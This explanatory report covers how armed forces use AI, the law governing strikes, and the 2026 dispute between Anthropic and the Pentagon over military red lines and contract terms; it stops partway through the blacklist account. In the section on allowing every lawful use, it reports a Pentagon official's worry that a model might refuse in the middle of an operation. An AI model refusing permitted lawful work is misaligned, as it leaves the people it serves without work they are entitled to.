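# Safe military use of AI and the questions companies and civil society have not settled

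## How armed forces use AI and who sets the rules

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in drone footage or drafting a supply plan. Armed forces have used narrow systems for years. Recently, commercial companies have begun selling them frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A single frontier model can both draft a personnel form and sort intercepted messages. Arms makers have also begun selling weapons that can pick out their own targets.

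Much of the public record on how armed forces use AI and who sets the rules comes from the United States. The Department of Defense had reported 378 separate uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. President Trump calls the department the Department of War, though only Congress can change the name in law.

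### Five groups of use

Military uses of AI fall roughly into five groups: administration and logistics, intelligence analysis, decision support for targeting, autonomous weapons, and cyber operations. They are grouped by task because the same product often has uses in several groups.

Among military uses of AI, administration has by far the most users. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million when ChatGPT and Grok were added (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said its typical uses included writing job descriptions and annual reports to Congress. He claimed that a report needing 200 hours of staff time could now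 take five (DefenseScoop, 2026, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*).

The use of AI in logistics looks similar but is closer to the fighting. When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, in what it calls Operation Epic Fury, US Transportation Command put data scientists on its operations floor, and they built roughly 33 small applications in two weeks. One of them read incoming State Department cables and summarised those that affected bases or overflight rights. The team then added data on aircraft and cargo, so that the commander could get a summary of the past day in about 15 seconds. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's data chief as saying that this job used to take four or five people hours. These figures don't show how often the tool skipped an important cable, which probably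 matters more for a summary than the time saved.

Armed forces use AI for intelligence analysis. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, and according to GAO, it detects and labels objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. Maven now also processes text, about 6 million pages a day according to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

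A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions, but leaves the decision to a person. The software company Palantir's Maven Smart System brings satellite images, radar, ship tracks and classified reports into one interface, and commanders use it to speed up targeting. Terrill reported that defence officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, later told a conference that it had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and a colleague there said it had more than 100,000 users, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. All of these figures come from officials with a programme to promote, and the strike figures don't show how many targets were correctly chosen.

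Officials' accounts of what the AI did are also hard to reconcile. Michael said in June 2026 that a specialist group draws up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps to decide when to strike a target that has already been selected. That seems to conflict with the claim that Maven helped to *identify* targets. The two accounts could both be true if software found objects in the imagery and people then decided separately which of them belonged on the list, but an outsider cannot tell from these statements whether that happened.

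An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to a guide by the Turkish broadcaster A News, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. In July 2026 the company Allen Control Systems announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen its Bullfrog, a gun turret that uses cameras and computer vision to shoot down drones. The trade press calls Bullfrog an autonomous weapon, but it does not meet this definition if its crew operates it so that a marine must approve each burst. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI. Israel's Harpy, designed before the current wave of AI, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the source.

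In cyber operations, software already works much faster than the people supervising it. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up a task force of eight to ten people to build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without needing an instruction for each one. Some agents play the attacker in exercises, and others search the Defense Department's own network every day. "Humans are all responsible for risk", the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, though he called the balance a "delicate dance" because the agents move so quickly. His command has chosen not to use commercial frontier models, partly because of cost.

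### One strike and the law that governs it

Suppose software flags a warehouse on the edge of a town as a rocket depot, and a commander considers bombing it. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on the attacker.

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law says an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A warehouse that held rockets last month but holds flour today fails this test. An image classifier may be very good at finding warehouses with lorries outside, but it cannot detect what the lorries carried.

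If the rockets are there but forty people are in the flats next door, the lawfulness of an attack depends on proportionality. The attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the commander expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The law does not specify how much harm a given advantage can justify. Software can estimate how many residents will be at home at three in the morning, but a person still has to weigh that number against the advantage of destroying the rockets.

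The duty of precaution requires a commander to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts change. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, cites Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and Rule 15 of the Red Cross study of customary law as sources of this duty. Customary law also binds states that never ratified the protocol, including the United States. Defenders have duties too, such as not placing rockets beside flats.

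The strongest humanitarian argument for military AI applies at this stage. A commander with more recent data on who is in a building can strike when fewer people are there, use a smaller bomb, or decide not to strike. The argument holds only if commanders use the information to make these choices, rather than simply to strike more targets.

Lawyers should have reviewed the missile long before anyone looked at this warehouse. A weapons review is a state's legal check, before fielding, that its forces can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of the same protocol requires every state that has joined it to conduct these reviews, and the United States conducts them under its own policy. If the missile has a new seeker that finds a building by matching it against stored images, the reviewers would want to know whether it can tell this warehouse from the similar one across the road, at night and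 in rain. The review covers the weapon's expected uses, so the commander still has to judge each particular strike.

Because the software that flagged the warehouse doesn't fire anything, a state may conclude that it isn't a weapon and never review it under this scheme. But if the software wrongly flags a flour store as a military target, the state can end up striking it with a missile that passed a thorough review.

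### In, on and out of the loop

Arguments about the commander's role usually rely on three labels. With a human *in* the loop, the system makes a proposal that a person must approve before anything happens. With a human *on* the loop, the system attacks unless a person stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, the system attacks and nobody can intervene.

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" identify who has to act for an attack to go ahead or stop, but they are a poor guide to how much anyone checks. Suppose two officers must each approve the strike on the warehouse. One has twenty minutes, the raw video, a second source and a record of how often the software has been wrong about warehouses. The other has a list of eighty targets, ten seconds for each, and a superior who wants the list finished by noon. Both are in the loop, but the second is highly prone to automation bias, the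 tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and may do little more than sign the approvals. A marine on the loop, watching a single turret with a hand on the stop switch, could well have more control than that officer.

Outsiders can infer little from the figures from Iran about how long people spent considering each target. At a rate of one target every three minutes, a hundred teams working in parallel would have had almost five hours for each target, while five teams would have had about fifteen minutes. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war began. A News similarly notes that, for autonomous weapons, public information often does not establish how far people took part in a given attack.

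US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many other states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", a stricter standard that has no agreed legal definition.

### From Project Maven to the July 2025 agreements

Commercial AI companies were once much warier of this work. In 2018 Google held a contract under Project Maven to help analyse footage from US military drones. In April about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that “Google should not be in the business of war”. About a dozen resigned. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition; a few weeks earlier, The Intercept (2018) had reported more than 700.

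Google gave way, and an executive reportedly told staff on 1 June that the company would not renew the contract. Six days later, Pichai published a set of principles. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that they ruled out technology “likely to cause overall harm”, including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. The word “vague” in the headline was fair. Google also said that it would keep working with armed forces in other ways, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the principles.

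The protest led Google to leave the project, but work on it continued. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project and which commanders used against Iran.

The companies then loosened their own rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on “military and warfare” uses from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. That November Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic arranged to supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. Google removed its 2018 commitments on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead AI development.

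On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the department may spend under each award, so actual spending may be lower. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not say which missions the work would support. The office did say in its announcement that staff could already use generative models in several military platforms, including the Maven Smart System.

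In 2018, Google's engineers on Project Maven were working on a specific task, analyzing drone footage, and could decide whether to take part. When a company supplies a general-purpose model, the customer chooses the tasks later. The company's staff can still object, but usage policies and contract terms determine what the customer may do with the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out publicly over permitted uses in early 2026, when the company sought to rule out autonomous weapons and surveillance. Claude was not included when the department expanded GenAI.mil in August.

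### Who can decide what

No single party controls the whole chain from the model to the strike.

| Party | What it can decide | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministries and commanders | What to buy, who may use it, which weapons pass review, whether to strike | They cannot make every supplier accept their terms, and courts may reject their reading of the law |
| AI companies | Whether to sell, on what terms, and how they train the model to respond | They may not see what a customer does on a classified network |
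| Arms makers and system builders, such as Palantir | How a model or sensor fits into a working system, including what the operator sees on screen | They do not choose the missions |
| Employees | Whether to do the work, and whether to protest | A rival's staff may do it instead |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | How it interprets the law and what it urges on states | It has no vote in treaty talks |
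| Campaign coalitions, such as Stop Killer Robots | Which demands to press, and in which forum | States can shut them out of the room |
| Legislatures | Budgets, statutes and inquiries | They depend on what the ministry tells them |

States could also write new international rules together, but the UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a few governments can hold up an agreement.

The people who build these systems deserve more attention in this debate. A designer who puts the "approve" button beside a confidence score and keeps the raw video three clicks away has already decided much of how an officer will check a target such as a warehouse.

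Within the Pentagon, the AI office sets policy and the military services carry it out. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering, according to GAO. It has since become the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump ordered federal agencies to say “super intelligence” instead of “AI”. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by late November 2026 the office’s website named only two officials, and spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. A former defence official told Vincent that reorganising is normal, but that the name of the person running Maven “isn't a minor detail”.

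A more basic problem is that the Pentagon, the body with the most power to set rules, has few people checking whether they are followed. Its office for overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials have acknowledged that weapons and other projects using AI do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

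### Three meanings of “safe”

Nearly everyone in the table would say that they want military AI to be safe. They often mean different things by it.

An engineer who calls a military AI system safe tends to mean that it works as intended. The warehouses it flags as rocket stores turn out to be rocket stores about as often as testers predicted, an enemy cannot easily fool it, and it does not take actions nobody asked for. A military lawyer is more likely to mean that people use it lawfully, so that a strike on a flagged warehouse satisfies all three legal duties. Campaigners and some of the companies' own staff worry more broadly that AI will make war or repression worse, for instance by making it easier to start a war or to watch a whole population.

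A system can be safe in one of these senses and dangerous in another. Face-recognition software may work flawlessly when a secret police force uses it to find dissidents. A lawful strike can still set off a larger war. A chatbot that makes frequent mistakes may do little damage if it only drafts job descriptions.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats responsible AI as the use of models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, according to GAO's summary. The case for this approach is that governments, unlike software companies, answer to voters and courts. The case against it is that the law can lag years behind the technology, and courts seldom see what happens on classified networks.

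A company's refusal to supply a model for autonomous weapons can be ambiguous. The company may believe that the model is too unreliable for the job, or that such weapons would make war worse even if they worked perfectly. Better test results would address the first objection but not the second.

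## Deciding which military uses to allow

A company has three broad options when a defence ministry wants to buy its frontier model. It can refuse. It can sell the model but set red lines, uses it will not allow under any conditions. Or it can accept a lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the customer use the model for any lawful purpose.

A company may accept one military project and decline another. Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarised. In April it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for “any lawful government purpose”.

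### Refusing the work

The best argument for refusing classified work is that the supplier cannot see what the customer does. Before Google signed its contract with the Pentagon, about 600 of its employees asked Sundar Pichai to turn it down. According to heise online's *Google closes AI deal with Pentagon*, they argued that Google cannot prevent misuse of a model used in secret. They gave lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples but wrote that their concern went further, so excluding only those two uses would not have satisfied them.

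The main argument against refusing military work is that another company usually takes it. After Google left Project Maven, Palantir and other contractors, until recently including Anthropic, took over the work, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. A company that leaves also loses any influence over how the customer tests and uses the system.

A company's refusal can still make things harder for the military. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* noted that when xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, officials admitted that replacing Anthropic's Claude with xAI's Grok would be a challenge. But the shortage was brief, because by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government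 And Anthropic*.

Employees also seem less able to make companies refuse military work than they were in 2018. Google fired more than two dozen people in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel. Transformer reports that Google staff learned of the company's 2026 Pentagon deal from news stories that colleagues shared in group chats.

### Selling with red lines

In February 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive argued for two limits on military use of Claude in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He said that the armed forces were already using Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, and that he wanted this to continue. The two exceptions he asked for were mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons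 that take humans out of the loop entirely.

His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models are not reliable enough to run them. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considers it incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would apply even if the model never made a mistake.

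Suppliers may also know things about a new technology that the customer does not. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*, Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that AI “fails in unpredictable ways” and that she hoped Anthropic was asking how to help the military use it safely. This is a good argument for letting a supplier ask questions and give warnings, but a weaker one for letting it forbid a use after the customer has heard the warning.

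*All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, makes a more political argument about weapons. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as orders to shoot at protesters, and the fear of refusal restrains leaders who might otherwise give them. An army of machines that always obeyed would remove that restraint, however accurate the machines were.

### Allowing every lawful use

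The Pentagon holds that a contractor should not decide how its tools are used for national security. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told reporters that Congress, the president and the agencies make the rules, and that letting one company add its own is “not democratic” (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Voters can remove a president whose military policy they dislike, but they can't remove a chief executive, who could also loosen or tighten the company's limits on military use without asking them.

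Michael also objects on practical grounds. He told SecurityWeek that Anthropic kept offering exceptions for particular uses, but that he could not predict everything the military might want to do with AI over the next 20 years. One of his examples is a hypersonic missile that leaves a commander about 90 seconds to respond. In a podcast interview transcribed in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), he claimed that Anthropic's answer to such a case was to call the company, but acknowledged that Anthropic denies this.

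The blogger who posted the transcript, a supporter of Michael's position, compares supplier restrictions with the "national caveats" he had to plan around in Kabul. He writes that the coalition might have 2,500 troops in a district but be able to send only 100 on combat missions, because the other troops' governments had forbidden them to fight. A commander with several AI suppliers, each with its own list of prohibited uses, could face a similar problem.

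Michael also worried that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation. He told Fortune (2026) that he had asked what would happen if “some refusal happened” in the next fight, when the Pentagon had only one supplier for its classified work. The concern is serious, but buying from several suppliers would largely address it, even if some of them kept their red lines.

Michael's argument from democracy is weaker than it appears when applied to autonomous weapons. According to Astral Codex Ten, no US statute deals specifically with them. Directive 3000.09 does, but it is a Pentagon policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. A lawful-use clause therefore lets the Pentagon set most of its own limits on autonomy. Congress could pass a law, but in April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) found little movement there.

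In the podcast, Michael also compared AI models with aircraft, saying that a company that sells the military a plane doesn't get to decide where it flies. That's true, but aircraft makers do publish speed and load limits, and a sensible air force pays attention to them. Anthropic's claim that its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons resembles a load limit. Its refusal to support mass surveillance is more like choosing the destination, so the comparison is a stronger argument against that red line.

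The two sides disagree about what Anthropic had forbidden. Michael spoke of 25 pages of restrictions, and on 20 November 2026 he was still complaining that the company barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei described only two exceptions. They may have been talking about different documents. Anthropic's general usage policy, which Breaking Defense quotes, forbids designing weapons and mentions “battlefield management applications”, while Amodei was describing the terms he had offered the Pentagon.

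Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another company. The Pentagon went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows the government to exclude it from contracts. Courts have since disagreed about whether the designation is legal.

### What the companies wrote

A company's public usage policy is a poor guide to what an army may do with its model, since a negotiated contract can replace the policy. The xAI *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which the company has since revised, banned spying and critically harming human life. No army could promise to avoid both, yet xAI has reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok for any purpose it deems lawful. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids tracking people without their consent, which is a large part of what intelligence agencies do.

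When an army runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer has no practical way to monitor how the army uses it, whatever the licence forbids. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 banned military and warfare uses, though Meta later exempted US defence users. The French company Mistral has released several models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict use.

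The table compares the terms that the four companies with Pentagon awards have stated or reportedly agreed.

| Company | Weapons | Surveillance | Words that leave room for argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it sought) | No fully autonomous weapons; partly autonomous ones are acceptable | No mass domestic surveillance | “fully”, “mass” |
| OpenAI | The model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | “where”, “intentionally” |
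| Google | The model should not be used for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control | The same clause covers domestic mass surveillance | “should”, “appropriate” |
| xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | “lawful” |

OpenAI's public promise is stricter than its contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as “social credit” scores. The contract language on the same page keeps the model from directing a weapon only where “law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control”, and it limits high-stakes decisions only where those same authorities require a person's approval. If the Pentagon decided that a weapon did not need human control, the published clause would not prevent the model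 from directing it, although OpenAI says its other safeguards would.

Google's wording is weaker still. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote on X that “should not” creates no enforceable obligation, unlike “shall not”. Transformer reports that the contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. The phrase about human oversight could apply to both halves of the sentence, in which case the clause would permit domestic mass surveillance under human supervision. A Google spokesperson described the company's position to Axios in much the same words, including the qualification about human oversight.

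### Human oversight and human responsibility

Google's contract refers to human oversight, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced “human responsibility for the use of force”, as The Intercept (2026) reported. These terms permit different things, though they sound alike.

Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to attack any armoured vehicle they find within a ten-kilometre square over the next hour, and then goes to a meeting. The commander is responsible for the result, and a court-martial could confirm that afterwards, but nobody is overseeing the attacks. For oversight, somebody would at least have to watch what the drones were doing and be able to stop them.

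Oversight alone doesn't make anyone accountable. A junior operator with a stop button might watch all twenty drones without the authority or information to call off an attack. If one of the drones hit a school bus, everyone in the chain of command could blame someone else. A good rule would require both a named person who answers for the attack and a person with enough time and information to prevent a bad one. The same person might fill both roles.

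Adding “appropriate” doesn't make either term much clearer. The US government has described the word in Directive 3000.09 as flexible, with a meaning that can vary by weapon and type of warfare. Astral Codex Ten points out that the institution that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Google promised “appropriate human oversight” when it dropped its 2018 commitments, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

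### Three cases from the battlefield

**Summarising intelligence reports.** An army analyst asks a model to condense 300 reports on a foreign missile brigade. All four companies' terms allow this, and Amodei explicitly supports lawful foreign intelligence work. But permission under OpenAI's contract depends on who employs the analyst. OpenAI says that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

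Summarizing military reports is a widely allowed use of AI, but a summary that omits an enemy brigade's latest move could still lead a commander to bomb people who have since moved into the brigade's old position.

A model might rank 80 possible targets by military value for an officer to approve or reject one by one. Anthropic's two exceptions don't cover this use because a person makes the final choice. OpenAI's clause permits it because, with the officer deciding, the model isn't directing a weapon independently. Google's clause mentions target selection, but the officer's approval would probably count as oversight. A lawful-use clause allows it if the strikes comply with the law of war.

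None of the published terms specifies how long the officer must spend on each target or what evidence the officer must see, so a rushed officer who approves the whole list complies with them about as well as a careful one. This case is the closest to what the United States says it did in Iran, so the red lines may have little effect on how armed forces mostly use these models today.

Suppose an operator picks out a truck on a drone's video feed, and jamming cuts the connection fifteen seconds before impact. Software on the drone follows the truck and hits it. Because a person selected the target, this looks like the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, which Amodei calls vital to the defence of democracy. If the truck instead drives into a tunnel and the drone attacks a similar truck nearby, the software has selected a new target with nobody able to intervene, and Anthropic's exception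 should apply. The same drone could do either, so a supplier would have to judge its design, including what it does when it loses sight of the first truck.

OpenAI's wording matters less here than its practice of keeping its models in the cloud, which a drone without a connection cannot reach. But Astral Codex Ten notes that a cloud model could steer a weapon while it is connected, much as human pilots fly drones remotely. Google's clause calls for oversight, which is impossible once the connection is lost, though the clause only says that the use “should not” happen. Under xAI's reported terms, the drone is acceptable if it is lawful.

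An arms maker may not need any of these four companies. A small program trained to track vehicles would suit the final fifteen seconds better than a large general-purpose model, and the arms maker could build it without accepting anyone else's red lines.

### Searching purchased location data

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell those records. Would it be lawful for a Pentagon office to buy a year of location data on people in an American city and ask a model to find everyone who regularly attends anti-war meetings?

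Much government surveillance that relies on purchased data may be legal. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's private records, but an agency that buys records from a willing seller can argue that it has not searched anybody. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that the government could buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar account, with one main exception for certain phone location data, based on a 2018 Supreme Court ruling.

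Even that exception may not help the people at the meetings. In the 2018 case, *Carpenter v. United States*, police had obtained location records from phone companies without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in a January 2021 memo that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it buys. Other laws could still apply, including rules on what intelligence agencies may keep and protections for political speech. But under a clause that permits “all lawful uses,” the agency's own lawyers mostly decide which uses are lawful.

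Agencies could buy such data long before they had frontier models, but they lacked the labour to exploit all of it. If an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's home, job, friends and habits from a year of location points, a million people would take about 500 working years. A model could do the same job on many computers at once. It can also find things that a keyword search misses, such as a message that criticises a politician without naming them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a "presumed loyalty" score for every citizen. Even if each record were harmless by itself, the score would be a powerful tool for a government that wanted to punish its opponents.

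The Pentagon's strongest reply is that it doesn't want to do this. Michael told Pirate Wires that the department did not want to intrude on people's privacy, and OpenAI says officials regard mass domestic surveillance as illegal. But according to SecurityWeek, Michael has also complained that Anthropic would not let the department “bulk-collect public information on people”. If officials don't count analyzing public or purchased data as surveillance, they can sincerely promise not to conduct mass surveillance and still run the search.

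US agencies have used words in unexpected ways before. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government uses "collecting" data to mean searching a database and "gathering" to mean filling it. A director of national intelligence could therefore tell Congress under oath that the National Security Agency did not collect data on millions of Americans, even though it did in the ordinary sense of the word.

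The companies' terms differ on the city search. Anthropic's exception would cover it, since the search profiles a large number of Americans. OpenAI's original contract referred only to “unconstrained monitoring” of private information, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims of protection misleading at best. On 2 March 2026 OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on “intentionally” tracking US persons, including with “commercially acquired” data. The new clause appears stricter than Anthropic's exception because it omits the word “mass” and so could protect a single person. But it covers only intentional tracking, so an agency might search for foreign visitors in the same data and learn a great deal about their American neighbours. Google's clause discourages the city search without forbidding it, and xAI's reported terms leave the matter to the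 law.

### Defining “mass” and “domestic”

A supplier that wants its red line to settle such cases has to define both words. It could define "mass" by the number of people in the data, but then an agency could split one large search into many small ones. It could instead define it by whether the agency had a reason to suspect each person before looking. That would protect the people at the meetings, but it would also stop investigators from asking which phones were near a bomb when it exploded. Such a search starts without a suspect and might save lives. A contract could allow searches like this if they covered a short time and a small area and a court approved them first.

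"Domestic" could refer to the person's citizenship, the person's location or the place where the agency obtained the data. An American student in Paris is domestic by citizenship but not by location, and the reverse is true of a Mexican tourist in Texas. Both are domestic under the third definition if the agency got their data from a US broker. OpenAI's clause protects "U.S. persons and nationals", a phrase that in US surveillance law generally includes permanent residents but not tourists.

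One workable definition of mass domestic surveillance is any search that builds profiles of people in the United States, or of US persons anywhere, whom the agency has no individual legal basis to investigate. It would cover purchased data and public posts as well as intercepted messages. The Pentagon could fairly object that the definition goes beyond current law, but a red line that went no further would add very little to a lawful-use clause.

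### People outside the United States

All these surveillance limits exclude most of the world's people. Mass surveillance of foreigners in their own countries is legal under US law, according to Astral Codex Ten, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's red line forbids it. A teacher in Nairobi loses as much privacy as a teacher in Ohio when an agency maps her movements. She also can't vote in American elections, so letting democracy set the rules, as Michael argues it should, would give her no say in them.

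Defenders of the distinction can reply that a government has far more power over its own people than over foreigners, because it can arrest them, tax them or bar them from voting. Surveillance at home can keep a ruling party in office and may leave voters no election in which to remove it. But spying on foreign armies is a normal part of defence and can prevent a war caused by a mistake about the other side's plans.

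This reply is persuasive for a teacher in a country at peace with the United States, but much less so for someone in a war zone, where the agency that tracks their phone may pass its findings to people choosing targets. It also justifies spying on armies and governments better than it justifies profiling whole populations. The objection applies less to the red lines on weapons, because the people near a US weapon when it attacks are mostly foreigners.

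A company could draft a broader rule. Anthropic's general usage policy forbids using its models to track “a person's physical location” without consent, and Breaking Defense notes that this covers everyone, not only US citizens. An army could not accept that rule as written, because it would forbid tracking an enemy commander. A version that let armed forces track combatants, but not profile everyone in a foreign city, would protect many more people. None of the four companies has publicly proposed one.

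## Writing limits into a government contract

A supplier's limits on the use of its AI bind an armed force only if the armed force has agreed to them, usually in a contract. Anthropic had such an agreement for Claude Gov, the version of its model for national security users, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. The usage policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supplier in that position depends on the wording of the contract and on what it can do if the customer breaks the contract.

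### The terms and what they do

A lawful-use clause lets the customer do whatever the law allows at the time. A named prohibition bans a described use even where the law would permit it, as Anthropic's two exceptions did. Many contracts take a middle course and refer to an outside rule, such as a statute or a Pentagon directive. The drafters then have to choose whether the contract follows the rule as it stood on a given date or as the government may later amend it.

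Other terms determine whether anyone can enforce these limits. An audit right lets the supplier, or someone both sides trust, inspect records of how the customer used the model. A termination right sets out who may end the contract and on what grounds. US government contracts normally let the government end the contract whenever it chooses, while a supplier has to negotiate for the right to do so. A flow-down clause requires a contractor to include the same terms in its subcontracts. This mattered for Claude because the Pentagon got the model through partner companies' platforms, and it was those partners who had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

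A supplier might sign a contract this year, and the Pentagon might rewrite Directive 3000.09 next year to let drones choose targets inside a marked zone with less human supervision. That change would affect different contract terms in very different ways.

| Term | Effect if the Pentagon loosens the directive |
|---|---|
| Lawful-use clause | The model becomes available for the new use at once |
| Named prohibition on autonomous weapons | The ban stands until both sides agree to change it |
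| Reference to the directive "as amended" | The limit loosens along with the directive |
| Reference to the directive as of the signing date | The old standard still governs this supplier's model |
| Audit right | The permitted uses stay the same, but the supplier can find out whether the new use has begun |
| Termination right | The supplier can leave only if a change of policy, and not just a breach, counts as grounds |
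| Flow-down clause | Subcontractors inherit whichever of these limits the main contract contains |

In this example, tying the contract to the directive as it stood on a given date limits the government less than it appears to, because the directive's existing wording is already flexible. Prohibiting a specific use by name is more effective, provided that the two sides have defined that use.

These limits do little for a supplier that never learns of a breach. Even a supplier that learns of one has modest remedies. US courts usually award money when the government breaks a contract and rarely order it to comply. If the supplier ends the contract instead, the model stays on the classified network until the customer removes it.

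### The contracts The Intercept obtained

Outsiders knew little about the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI until The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, warfighting and automated decisions.

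All four agreements require the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI in war, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The prototype agreements don't show which tools later reached a battlefield, but they suggest that the companies stay in contact with the Pentagon rather than just handing over a finished model.

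That closeness could make a supplier better informed, and it might be how an engineer first notices that a tool is doing something the contract forbids. But it does not replace an audit right, because an auditor can ask for the logs, while a company in an exchange learns only what the other side chooses to pass on.

The papers also reveal little about the most sensitive work. They include one contract for deployment on a classified network, OpenAI's. The Intercept is still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent papers for the other three companies.

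### From a contract demand to a blacklist

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and the relationship was good. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic did not allow for its commercial customers.

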